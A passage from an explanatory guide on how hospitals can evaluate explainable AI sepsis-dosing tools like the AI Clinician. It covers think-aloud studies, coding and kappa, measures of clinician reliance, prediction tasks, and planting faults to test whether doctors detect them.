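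After watching the rounds, the researchers changed what they tested. Staff largely followed protocol when they started antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors for suspected sepsis, and they saw little room for software there. They differed much more over how much fluid to give and how to withdraw treatment from a recovering patient. They also gave small treatments as tests, such as a little fluid to see how the patient responded. A supplier that demonstrates its tool on a patient's first hour may therefore be showing it where doctors need it least. For the woman with pneumonia, the decision at hour 8 about how to withdraw the vasopressor deserves at least as much attention as the decisions at hour 0.

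A hospital can do the same over a few shifts. Observers should write down who decides on a dose, who gives it, what they look at first, what interrupts them and what happens when two people disagree. They should include a night shift and a handover, since more senior staff are available during morning rounds than at 3 a.m.

A human-factors pilot of the AI Clinician shows why it matters who gives the dose. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) asked doctors and nurses from three London hospitals to describe each step of sepsis care (the paper gives the number of participants as both eight and nine). Some of the researchers had helped to develop the system. The team learned that nurses adjust vasopressors within a range that a doctor has prescribed, and that only experienced nurses may do so. Nurses work towards a target blood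 pressure, but the AI Clinician has no such target.

Staff then worked through one real case, a 45-year-old woman, at four, seven and ten hours. By the tenth hour her blood pressure was 96, and the AI Clinician recommended cutting her vasopressor to a quarter of its current dose and doubling her fluid. A senior nurse could not see why the system recommended any vasopressor once the patient had reached her target pressure. A staff nurse would have cut the fluid and left the vasopressor unchanged. If the screen shows nurses a dose without the pressure it should achieve, they can't tell when to stop giving the drug.

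A junior doctor told Micocci and colleagues that at night, with fewer staff around, the AI's advice would be worth following only if it was sensible and matched the doctor's own view. Otherwise the doctor would want a second opinion. Advice that doctors follow only when they already agree with it changes very few doses, and a second opinion may not be available at night. But the interviews were remote and covered a single patient, so they show how staff expect to behave at night, which may differ from what they do.

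### Running a think-aloud session

The choice of cases largely determines what a session can reveal. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) used moments when the AI Clinician's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients, to make participants weigh the advice. In two of the four cases, however, most senior doctors who saw no advice chose the same treatment as the system, so agreement in those cases is weak evidence of its influence. The hospital should therefore have a few doctors decide each candidate case without the tool first. A set of six could include two recommendations that fit usual practice, two defensible ones that depart from it, one with a planted fault, and a case with an outdated measurement.

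Participants also need time to learn the interface. In the study of a kidney and obstetric care tool reported in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), every participant had the same scripted tutorial, on a case that didn't appear again. Some participants used the tool for their first five cases and others worked without it first, so that practice would not favour either condition. The researchers also warned everyone that the AI could be wrong.

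A hospital that wants to know whether doctors catch a system's errors should not vouch for the system when introducing it. In the 2026 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues told physicians that expert clinicians had validated the model and that its information was generally accurate, though it could make mistakes. A doctor who has just heard this will probably question the advice less.

Once the case starts, the researcher should say as little as possible. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a researcher trained in cognitive psychology sat with two clinicians in their usual workplace and spoke only if they fell silent for about ten seconds. The clinicians spoke their native Italian, a sensible option for any hospital with international staff. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) also avoided explicit prompts in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think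 aloud protocols*, in which ten oncologists assessed a system that predicts the return of lung cancer.

The researcher can safely remind the doctor to think aloud by asking "What are you thinking right now?", but asking "Did you notice the lactate?" would give away a planted fault. Questions about reasons can wait until the doctor has decided. If she asks for a test that the session can't provide, the researcher should note the request and can ask what she would do without it. In the 2023 study, 11 of the 24 clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or a leg raise, which shows whether more fluid would help.

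Evaluators should record the screen and log the time of each click, including which panel the doctor opened and which values she changed. They may then find that a doctor who called an explanation convincing had it open for two seconds. A record of what was on the screen can also reveal influence that participants don't report. One patient in the 2026 study may have had too much fluid. Of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. Nine of the 12 gave them, but they differed on whether they thought the AI had affected their decision.

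Thinking aloud also changes how people work. A doctor who has to put each step into words may check more carefully than usual, especially if asked to explain it as if to a trainee, as the physicians in the 2026 study were. Participants in both sepsis studies joined by video call and worked on one patient at a time, so the time they took and the mistakes they noticed are a poor guide to what they would do while caring for eight patients and being interrupted by phone calls.

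### From a transcript to a change in the design

Researchers analyse the recordings by coding them. A code is a short label for something a participant says or does, with a rule for when it applies. In the 2026 study, three researchers labelled each idea about what was wrong with the patient, each doubt and each plan. They also noted which information the physician was using and whether the physician kept the plan. At least two of them coded each transcript.

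Suppose the woman with pneumonia is at hour 8 and the system recommends stopping her vasopressor. Her latest lactate value, 3 mmol/L, dates from before she started the drug. An invented doctor says:

> "Stop it altogether. Pressure's 70, lactate's only 3, so... no, hang on, that's from before we started the pressor. I don't know that she's clearing it. I'm not stopping on that. Halve it and send another one."

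According to the log, she had the feature-importance chart open for 40 seconds and saw the time of the measurement only when she opened the lactate history. The evaluators apply two codes:

- **Notices outdated input**: the doctor says that a measurement is too old for the present decision. Opening the history without comment does not count.
- **Adapts the plan to learn more**: the doctor changes part of the recommendation and orders a test or sets a time to look again.

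If several doctors find the problem this late, or miss it, the designers should show the age of each measurement beside its bar in the chart. They should also put a warning next to the dose when an important measurement was taken before the last change in treatment. New participants can then try the revised screen on the same case.

Two people should code a sample separately before they compare notes, because discussion can hide how unclear the rules were. Suppose they code 100 excerpts and each uses "notices outdated input" 20 times, including 15 times on the same excerpts. They agree on 90 excerpts, 15 with the code and 75 without it. That sounds good, but two people who rarely use a code will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

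κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.69, the coders should review the ten excerpts they disagreed on, tighten the rule and code a fresh sample. At least one coder should know intensive care, since an outsider could mistake a routine remark for doubt.

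### AI Clinician Explorer

For the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on the records of 18,143 patients from a newer version of the Boston database and gave it an interactive screen, AI Clinician Explorer. Users can search for patients and step through a hospital stay in four-hour blocks. For each block, the screen shows the value the system assigns to possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and how often doctors chose each one. It also shows which measurements placed the patient in the assigned group. Participants used a simplified version in which the researchers chose the patient, the moment and the explanation, so the study provides little evidence of how doctors would explore the full tool.

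Fifteen senior physicians and nine less senior clinicians took part. Each decided whether to raise, lower or maintain four patients' fluids and vasopressor. They saw no AI for the first patient and a recommendation in words for the second. For the third, the screen added a chart of the five measurements that best explained the patient's group. For the fourth, it showed five alternative treatments instead, with the system's score for each and how common it was.

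Participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with the text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Ratings for the alternatives were also higher, but those differences could be chance. Neither participants' confidence in their own treatment choices nor their agreement with the AI changed reliably. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in about 42 per cent of decisions (10 of 24) whichever version they saw, compared with 33 per cent (8 of 24) when they saw no advice.

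Participants also rated the cases with alternative treatments 1.08 points harder than those without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the extra information gave them more to consider. But the versions always came in the same order, so participants may have been tired by the fourth patient.

The transcripts are more informative than the agreement rates. Seven of the 24 participants ignored the AI in all three decisions where they saw it. Three considered each recommendation as a whole, following it when they were unsure and overruling it when they were confident. Two relied on at least part of the advice every time (the paper calls this group both "Rely" and "Trust"). The other 12 negotiated by accepting the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor, changing a dose, or delaying part of the treatment. One of them wanted to give fluids first and add the vasopressor within a couple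 of hours if the fluids didn't work.

Even the negotiators made half of their 36 decisions without any visible influence from the AI, and three decisions per person are too few to sort doctors into fixed types. The same doctor may ignore advice on an easy patient and negotiate over a difficult one, so it is safer to apply the labels to individual decisions than to doctors.

The sessions also exposed design problems that a supplier could fix before a larger trial. One of the system's standard fluid doses was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Another couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart didn't show the reason because it covered only how the system had grouped the patient.

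### Eight types of information

In the 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues split the screen into smaller pieces, which they call reasoning cues, to see what each one did. Their model found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and drew all its information from them. The 25 participants were fellows, who have finished their general training and are specialising. Each worked through four complex cases, three with different AI screens and one without AI. The seven screens combined eight types of information:

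| Information | How it influenced physicians | When it was most useful to them |
|---|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | No influence observed | No clear use |
| Unusual features | They looked again at conflicting signs | After forming their own impression, or when the patient wasn't improving |
| Risk of an outcome | A high or low risk confirmed their plans, and a middling one prompted a small trial of treatment | When the outcome matched their goal, such as getting the patient off vasopressors |
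| Difference in risk between plans | They chose the plan with the better outcome, or felt free to follow their usual practice if there was no difference | When several plans seemed reasonable |
| How common a plan was | A common plan reassured them, and a rare one made them doubt it | When trials and guidelines gave no answer |
| Whether most clinicians chose the same plan | They leaned towards the majority, or concluded that there was no single right answer | When they were torn between treatments |
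| Mention of a plan | They considered a treatment they might have missed | When the plan was realistic for the patient |
| Recommended plan | They accepted, adapted or argued against it | In routine cases, as confirmation of the guidelines |

An agreement score would have missed one effect of the information about unusual features. For one woman, the screen flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for more evidence, decided that the disease had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, so the warning helped them reach a bolder decision rather than a more cautious one.

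Rejected advice could be useful too. When the system favoured giving another woman neither fluids nor vasopressors, one physician looked for reasons to disagree. The physician noticed that the patient was passing no urine and suspected kidney failure caused by liver disease, which was a reason to start a vasopressor.

The tool can also influence decisions in more worrying ways. One physician wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that almost nobody had done this for similar patients, and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. But a rare treatment isn't necessarily a bad one. Another physician planned to stop a patient's second vasopressor without giving fluids or diuretics, but the tool had too few similar patients to evaluate that plan. After trying other combinations, the physician gave diuretics and kept both vasopressors. The lack of data may have influenced the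 physician to choose a plan that the tool could score. A hospital should check its logs for this pattern.

Physicians valued the information most when they already saw more than one reasonable plan. They wanted figures from identifiable groups of patients and were frustrated when the tool offered unrealistic options or had no data on the plan they were considering. The study did not score the quality of their decisions, so it can't show which of these influences would have helped patients.

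### What accept-or-reject measures miss

Researchers most often measure a tool's influence by counting how often people accept its advice. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that they depend too heavily on these counts, trust ratings, and performance on the AI's own task. Doctors can accept part of a recommendation, which a simple count may not capture. A tool that seems useful in a study may be useless on the ward if its advice appears only after the doctor has entered the order. Wrong advice may still prompt a medical test that helps the patient. Doctors also find unplanned uses for these tools, such as showing an explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

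*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) later quantified partial acceptance in an experiment with 228 US critical-care physicians, who were each given four to six complex cases. Five specialists had rated every treatment option without seeing the AI's advice. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a top-rated option in 56.3 per cent of decisions. Always following the advice would have reduced that to 31.8 per cent, so an evaluation that counted acceptance as success would have given higher scores to worse decisions.

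These physicians often chose an option next to the recommended one, such as the recommended amount of fluid with one step more vasopressor. When the advice was poor, they did this in 38.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 25.5 per cent for physicians without AI. When the advice was good, they did it in 21.3 per cent, compared with 48.7 per cent without AI. This suggests that they adapted the advice selectively. But the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and with only six cases the result may depend on where the best treatments happened to lie among the options.

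The experiment also shows why a hospital shouldn't estimate effects from think-aloud sessions. After the earlier sessions, the researchers had suggested that less direct information might support doctors better than a recommendation. In the experiment, physicians who saw only treatments to avoid chose a top-rated option in 42.9 per cent of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Physicians without AI chose one in 47.1 per cent of decisions, and none of the three types of advice changed that rate by a statistically significant amount. The 2023 study was far too small to settle such questions, because ten matches in 24 decisions are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 24 to 61 per cent.

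Even so, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues don't want to abandon measures of reliance, and the experiment shows why they are worth keeping. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8 per cent of decisions with AI, compared with 8.0 per cent without it, and the increase was not reliably smaller when the advice was poor. A simple count revealed that danger, and counting also suits tests with planted faults, because a doctor who slightly adapts a dangerous dose has still made a mistake.

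For ordinary cases, the hospital should record fluid and vasopressor decisions separately, with the dose, the timing and any test the doctor orders. The record would then show that the doctor at hour 8 accepted a reduction in the vasopressor while waiting for a new lactate result, whereas an accept-or-reject count would show only that she rejected the advice.

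## Testing whether users understand the policy and find its faults

A doctor who understands the dosing policy should be able to predict what it will recommend and notice when a recommendation is wrong. The hospital can test both skills without relying on doctors' opinions of the tool. It can ask doctors to predict recommendations and compare their answers with the policy's output, and it can plant faults and check whether doctors notice them.

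### Four prediction tasks

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects tasks that measure understanding by what people can do with an explanation. Four require a prediction, and these don't measure understanding if the explanation already contains the answer.

| Task | What the user predicts | What gives the answer away | Question about the woman with pneumonia |
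|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | The policy's action in a given state | The recommendation, or the list of action values | How much fluid and vasopressor will the system recommend at hour 4? |
| Goal | The outcome that the policy's reward favours | A description of the reward | Does the reward favour her survival or a pressure above 65? |
| Sub-goal | What the next few actions are meant to achieve | A predicted trajectory | Do the next doses serve to clear her lungs or to take her off the vasopressor? |
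| Counterfactual | A change in the state that would alter the action | A counterfactual explanation for the same patient | Would she get more or less vasopressor with a lactate of 6? |

Next-action questions are the easiest to prepare, because the evaluators only have to run the policy on a set of patients. But a bedside tool nearly always displays the recommended dose, so the hospital has to split the session. Doctors first explore some patients with the full tool, then predict the doses for new patients while the tool hides the recommendation and the action values. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, so offering four or five of them as answers is more practical than listing them all.

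Gyevnar and Towers warn that such questions may reveal little about a policy that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal. The objection is weaker for sepsis, where a patient's record has about 14 steps. Even so, a doctor could predict every dose correctly and not realise that the doses add up to too much fluid.

For the goal task, a developer trains several policies with different rewards, and the user has to work out which reward produced the policy on the screen. This only works if the rewards lead to different treatment. Zhang and colleagues trained their hypotension (low blood pressure) advice system with three rewards: one for raising the pressure, one for lowering the risk of death at each step, and one for final survival. The three policies were largely similar, but they differed for a group of patients with borderline low pressure and otherwise unremarkable measurements.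 For these patients, the pressure-based policy favoured a vasopressor and the other two favoured no treatment. Those patients would make a good test question, but for most of the others, users couldn't tell the three goals apart even with a perfect explanation.

Sub-goals are harder to score because nobody can determine a policy's true sub-goal objectively. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that researchers may have to label states by hand. The AI Clinician's reward covers only survival, so a label such as "clearing the lungs" would be a specialist's interpretation of its doses. The hospital can avoid the problem by describing how a patient changes over the next 12 hours and asking users which doses the policy would recommend at each step, since the evaluators can compute those doses.

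The counterfactual task is the most useful one for the hospital. With the fault planted earlier, the policy halves the woman's vasopressor dose when her lactate is 6. A doctor who relies on medical training will answer that the dose goes up, which shows that she hasn't noticed what the policy does. Evaluators can check any proposed change by entering it into the policy, although finding the smallest change takes much more computing. If the tool offers counterfactuals, the test should use a patient the doctor hasn't seen.

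### Correcting for guesses

If a policy withholds vasopressors in 70 per cent of states, a participant who always answers "none" scores 70 per cent without looking at any explanation. The figure is realistic. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, analysed a sepsis policy whose three most common recommendations all left out vasopressors and together covered 67.7 per cent of states. In Zhang and colleagues' data, doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors in 83 per cent of hourly time steps.

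A corrected score measures how far a participant improves on the best constant guess:

corrected score = (share correct − share correct by guessing) / (1 − share correct by guessing)

A score of 1 means that every answer was right, and 0 means that the participant did no better than the guess. In a test of 20 patients, 14 of whom get no vasopressor:

| Participant | Correct answers | Share correct | Corrected score |
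|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "none" | 14 | 70% | (0.70 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0 |
| Has learned something about the policy | 17 | 85% | (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Expects vasopressors too often | 12 | 60% | (0.60 − 0.70) / 0.30 = −0.33 |

The evaluators could also choose ten patients who get the drug and ten who don't, so that a participant who gives the same answer every time scores only 50 per cent. They shouldn't tell participants the split.

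Doctors can also score well by predicting what they would do themselves, because a policy trained on doctors' records will often agree with them. The correction doesn't remove this advantage. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, and here that group's score would show how well doctors can predict the policy from medical training alone. If doctors without the tool have a corrected score of 0.40 and doctors with it have 0.50, the tool has added only 0.10. The test should also include enough patients for whom the policy departs from usual practice, because only those cases can show whether doctors understand the policy or are relying on their knowledge of medicine.

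### Identifying a goal in a game

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried the goal task on 100 members of the public in North America and the UK. They trained four versions of a program to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each version got its reward for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible.

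Participants saw a moment from a game along with an explanation and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and rated from 1 to 5 how well they had understood each method.

| What participants saw | Correct | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the software in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
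| A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Its next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they had understood the written description of the next action about as well as the video, but their accuracy after reading it was close to chance. Answers given with high confidence were no more reliable. Of the 48 answers people were very confident about after reading the description, 20.8 per cent were right, compared with 60.3 per cent of the 58 such answers after the video.

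Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. With the expected rewards, they were right half the time about the version that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but their accuracy on the other three was close to chance. After reading the next action, they were right about the survival version 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, when it was the answer to 100, so part of that success came from a preference for choosing "survive".

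The saliency map misled people, and their most common answer for every goal was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread the map when the features they think matter for a goal differ from those the software relies on. A doctor could misread an importance chart in the same way and miss the planted lactate fault.

The study had no group without an explanation, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a description of the next action can serve as the baseline instead. Compared with that baseline, the video raised scores by about 24 percentage points. With only four questions per method, however, a single mistake had a large effect on a person's score. Some participants also said the survey or the explanations confused them. Because the video worked by showing people more of the software's behaviour, a sepsis version would be limited by the same lack of recordings as ASQ-IT.

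### Finding out why a robot failed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether laypeople could find the cause of a failure. Their tool adds a second model to a world model, which predicts how an action will change the environment. The second model works backwards from the result the user wanted to the situation in which the software would have taken the right action. The tool displays that situation as a picture.

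Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. In each, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that common sense wouldn't help. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a picture of what the robot had expected beside each snapshot. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was right, so guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

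| What the researchers changed | Correct with expected pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The groups took about the same time per scenario, 3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without. This is strong evidence that the pictures helped with this task, but the task was well suited to pictures. If a picture of the expected kitchen contains a stove and the snapshot doesn't, the user only has to spot the difference. The researchers had also picked out the moment when the robot went wrong, which a doctor would have to find.

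The faults were in the environment, and the robot's policy stayed the same. Singh and colleagues had trained it to be brittle, so that it would fail when anything moved. The closest equivalent in sepsis is a bad input, such as an outdated lactate or an unrecorded fluid loss. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people can find a fault in the policy itself. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, even though it had struggled in every scenario they watched.

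Studies of whether counterfactual explanations help users find a policy's faults have had mixed results. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants were significantly better at identifying a flawed game-playing agent when they had counterfactual explanations. *ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactuals that changed the software's earlier actions, and found that they did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures any better than explanations that suggested no change. Users still rated the counterfactuals higher on every measure of quality and felt significantly more confident after seeing them.

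### How far these results carry over to clinicians

The percentages don't apply to intensive-care doctors. A layperson has few expectations about how software should play Ms. Pacman, and Singh and colleagues chose strange recipes so that participants would have none. Doctors have strong expectations about treatment, which help them notice an absurd dose but may also lead them to assume that the policy recommended a normal-looking dose for the normal reason.

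The methods may also rank differently among doctors. Participants had only minutes to learn a technical chart of expected rewards, and doctors with proper training might use it much better. Doctors might also do worse than the public with a method that needs uninterrupted attention.

People's tendency to overestimate their understanding is more likely to carry over. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with different tasks, in which people also performed poorly but were highly confident. The mismatch between doctors' ratings and their prescriptions in the AI Clinician experiment also supports this. The hospital should therefore ask for a confidence rating with every answer. A doctor who is wrong but confident will probably give the dose, when they might have asked a colleague if they were unsure.

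### Turning clinical hazards into planted faults

To test whether doctors find faults, evaluators need faults that specialists agree are dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) provides a starting point. The team, which included developers of the AI Clinician, was building parts of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often doctors' decisions in the Boston records matched each hazard.

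| Hazard | Patient | Dangerous treatment | How often doctors gave it to such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| B | Pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2.5% |
| C | Pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
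| D | Pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of 15 or more | The maximum fluid dose, above 240 ml an hour | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Doctors sometimes use it to judge whether a patient needs fluid, though Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide.

Doctors may have had good reasons for many of the decisions behind the high percentages for A and C. Untreated patients with low pressure tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate the low reading. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the team tried to exclude such patients. A very high pressure can also be intentional, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. The evaluators therefore have to write cases that rule out such justifications. For hazard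 A, the patient could have a pressure of 48, a rising lactate and almost no urine, with full treatment still the agreed aim.

The original AI Clinician recommended hazardous treatment less often than doctors gave it for A, B and D, with no reliable difference for C. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous recommendations fell from 20,079 to 18,929, out of 984,269 data points. They present this as a 12 per cent reduction compared with doctors, but the retrained system still made about 94 per cent as many hazardous recommendations as the original. A hospital that plants faults in a policy to test users can't assume the rest of the policy is sound, so specialists have to check the other cases too.

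Evaluators can plant a hazard by joining two policies, as Amitai and colleagues did with their simulated car. One policy is in control until a trigger occurs, then the other takes over. For hazard A, the sepsis policy would work normally until the pressure fell below 55, and a second policy would then withhold treatment. The tool has to generate its explanations from the joined policy. If evaluators only replace the dose on the screen, the explanation will still describe the sound policy, and doctors may react to the mismatch.

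Doctors can spot these four faults without an explanation. Any intensive-care doctor can see that a patient with a pressure of 48 needs treatment, for example, so catching hazard A is no evidence that the explanation helped. The test also needs hidden faults, where the present dose looks acceptable but the policy chose it for a bad reason. Researchers have found several such faults in sepsis policies that could serve as templates.

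### Faults that experts have found in real policies

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They looked for suspicious cases, in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual practice or the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient had. For each selected patient, they simulated five courses of treatment under the policy and compared them with the patient's measurements and clinical notes.

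The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were removing excess fluid. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor. In the patient's state, doctors had most often given 30 ml and no vasopressor (161 times). They had chosen the policy's treatment 6 times out of 632. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161, so the model rated the rare treatment higher.

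The second patient died of lung disease, including advanced lung cancer, yet all five simulations ended in survival, two of them after four hours. The model's inputs didn't include the cancer, and restricting fluids and vasopressors wouldn't have treated it.

To check whether these were isolated cases, Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. In 99 of them, doctors most often gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, and a large dose in 49. In an even more widespread error, 52.8 per cent of simulated patients who left intensive care and survived were still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9 per cent of the real patients in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off the drug and watch them before discharge.

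The way the developers prepared the records was partly responsible. They cut off each record after 20 four-hour blocks and attached the patient's final outcome to the last block. A critically ill patient whose treatment continued beyond that point therefore seemed to leave immediately. They also recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each block, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last block appeared to leave while still on it.

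Gross used COOL-MC to find a different kind of fault. COOL-MC combines explanations with model checking, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. Gross applied it to a benchmark with 716 patient states, built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients. In this model, the best possible policy leads to survival in 87.5 per cent of cases and the worst in 63.3 per cent. Gross's trained policy reached the maximum, so an evaluation based on survival alone would not have revealed the fault.

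To see which measurements the policy relied on, Gross removed them one at a time and recalculated the survival probability. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered the probability most. A second method, which shuffles a measurement's values between patients and counts how many recommendations change, ranked the same input first in 93.4 per cent of states. The policy may therefore mostly continue or adjust the last dose and depend little on how the patient has changed.

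A less worrying possibility is that the network used the previous dose mainly to tell states apart, since it first learned by copying a table of the best action for each state. But relying on the previous dose could still fail with real patients, whose previous dose may have been a mistake. For example, after the woman received a large volume of fluid at hour 0, such a policy might recommend more at hour 4, when her lungs are already wet. No clinician took part in Gross's analysis, so it doesn't show whether one could have used the tool to find the problem.

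Zhang and colleagues did involve clinicians, who could inspect every recommendation because there were only 19 groups of patients. Some recommendations made sense, such as withholding vasopressors from patients whose only worrying sign was borderline blood pressure. In two other groups, the policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses, while their doctors were more cautious because of those doses.

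The most troubling advice came from two of the three policies, which recommended no treatment for the two groups with the lowest pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the software may have learned that treating these patients brings little benefit because doctors saw no way to save them. Critics found similar under-treatment of the sickest patients in early sepsis models, and evaluators could plant a similar fault in a policy. However, the clinicians can only suspect that the advice was wrong, because nobody knows what the right recommendation would have been.

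### Scoring hits, false alarms and time

In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), participants had to report abnormal behaviour in game-playing software. The study measured the share of abnormal decisions they found and the share of their reports that were wrong. It used peer review to judge any report of behaviour that the researchers hadn't planted. The hospital should do the same, since a doctor may find a real fault that nobody knew about.

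Suppose the hospital prepares 20 cases, eight with faulty recommendations and 12 with sound ones. Four of the faulty cases use the hazards in the table. The other four contain hidden faults: in two the dose falls as lactate rises, and in two it mostly repeats the previous dose. A hidden fault must already affect the recommendation in its case, or accepting the dose would be correct. The evaluators record three things:

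- **Full hit**: the doctor rejects a faulty dose within three minutes and names what the policy handles wrongly.
- **False alarm**: the doctor rejects a sound dose.
- **Time**: the clock runs from the moment the case appears until the doctor decides, and she may continue after three minutes.

Three invented doctors might produce these results:

| Doctor | Faulty doses rejected | Full hits | False alarms | Correct decisions | Median time |
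|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 16 of 20 | 100 seconds |
| Suspicious | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 20 | 35 seconds |
| Trusting | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 20 | 15 seconds |

The careful doctor rejected seven of the eight faulty doses, but she blamed the wrong measurement for one and took almost four minutes on another, so she had five full hits. The suspicious doctor rejected nearly every dose, including all the faulty ones. The trusting doctor accepted all eight faulty doses, but still scores higher than the suspicious doctor if only correct decisions are counted.

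A better summary subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of faulty doses rejected:

careful: 7/8 − 3/12 ≈ 0.63

suspicious: 8/8 − 9/12 = 0.25

trusting: 0/8 − 0/12 = 0

Anyone who rejects faulty and sound doses at the same rate scores 0. The score measures whether doctors can tell faulty doses from sound ones, and the full hits show whether they know what is wrong with the faulty ones. The hospital should report both, because a doctor who rejects a dose for the wrong reason may accept the next dose affected by the same fault.

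A test with eight faults in 20 cases understates how much false alarms matter. The original AI Clinician recommended one of the four hazardous treatments in about 2 per cent of the data points. At that rate, 1,000 recommendations would include 20 faulty ones. The careful doctor would reject 17 or 18 of them, but also about 245 of the 980 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of her rejections would be mistaken. A mistaken rejection may do no harm if her own dose is just as good, but it takes time, and the system could hardly improve her treatment if she overruled it that often.

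Time works best as a limit and a secondary result. Gyevnar and Towers call it easy to measure but very noisy. The trusting doctor was fastest because she didn't check anything, and in the Ms. Pacman study, people who took longer overall were only slightly more accurate.

Once a doctor discovers that the policy mishandles lactate, she will look for the same fault in the next case. The evaluators should therefore also vary the order of the cases between doctors and report the first encounter with each fault separately. They shouldn't tell doctors how many faults there are, or doctors will keep looking until they have found that number.

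Developers can go further and try to repair the fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses this kind of repair to evaluate explanation methods. For the sepsis system, the supplier's engineers could predict which of the 20 recommendations their repair will change, and the evaluators could then run the repaired policy to check. The test for doctors ends with a decision on a screen, so a bedside simulation would be needed to test whether they would stop the same dose with a patient in front of them.

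### Why a discovered fault is not enough

A fault found with a tool is weak evidence that the tool works, though a supplier may present it as proof, because reviewers might have found the fault without it. Ji and colleagues found serious problems, but they had the patients' full clinical notes, which revealed the lung cancer and the uncomplicated recovery from surgery. A specialist with those notes and a plain list of recommended doses might have objected to the 848 ml of fluid just as quickly. The simulated trajectories probably contributed more to the discovery that patients were leaving intensive care on vasopressors, because that error was in the model's predictions, but nobody reviewed the same cases without the trajectories to check.

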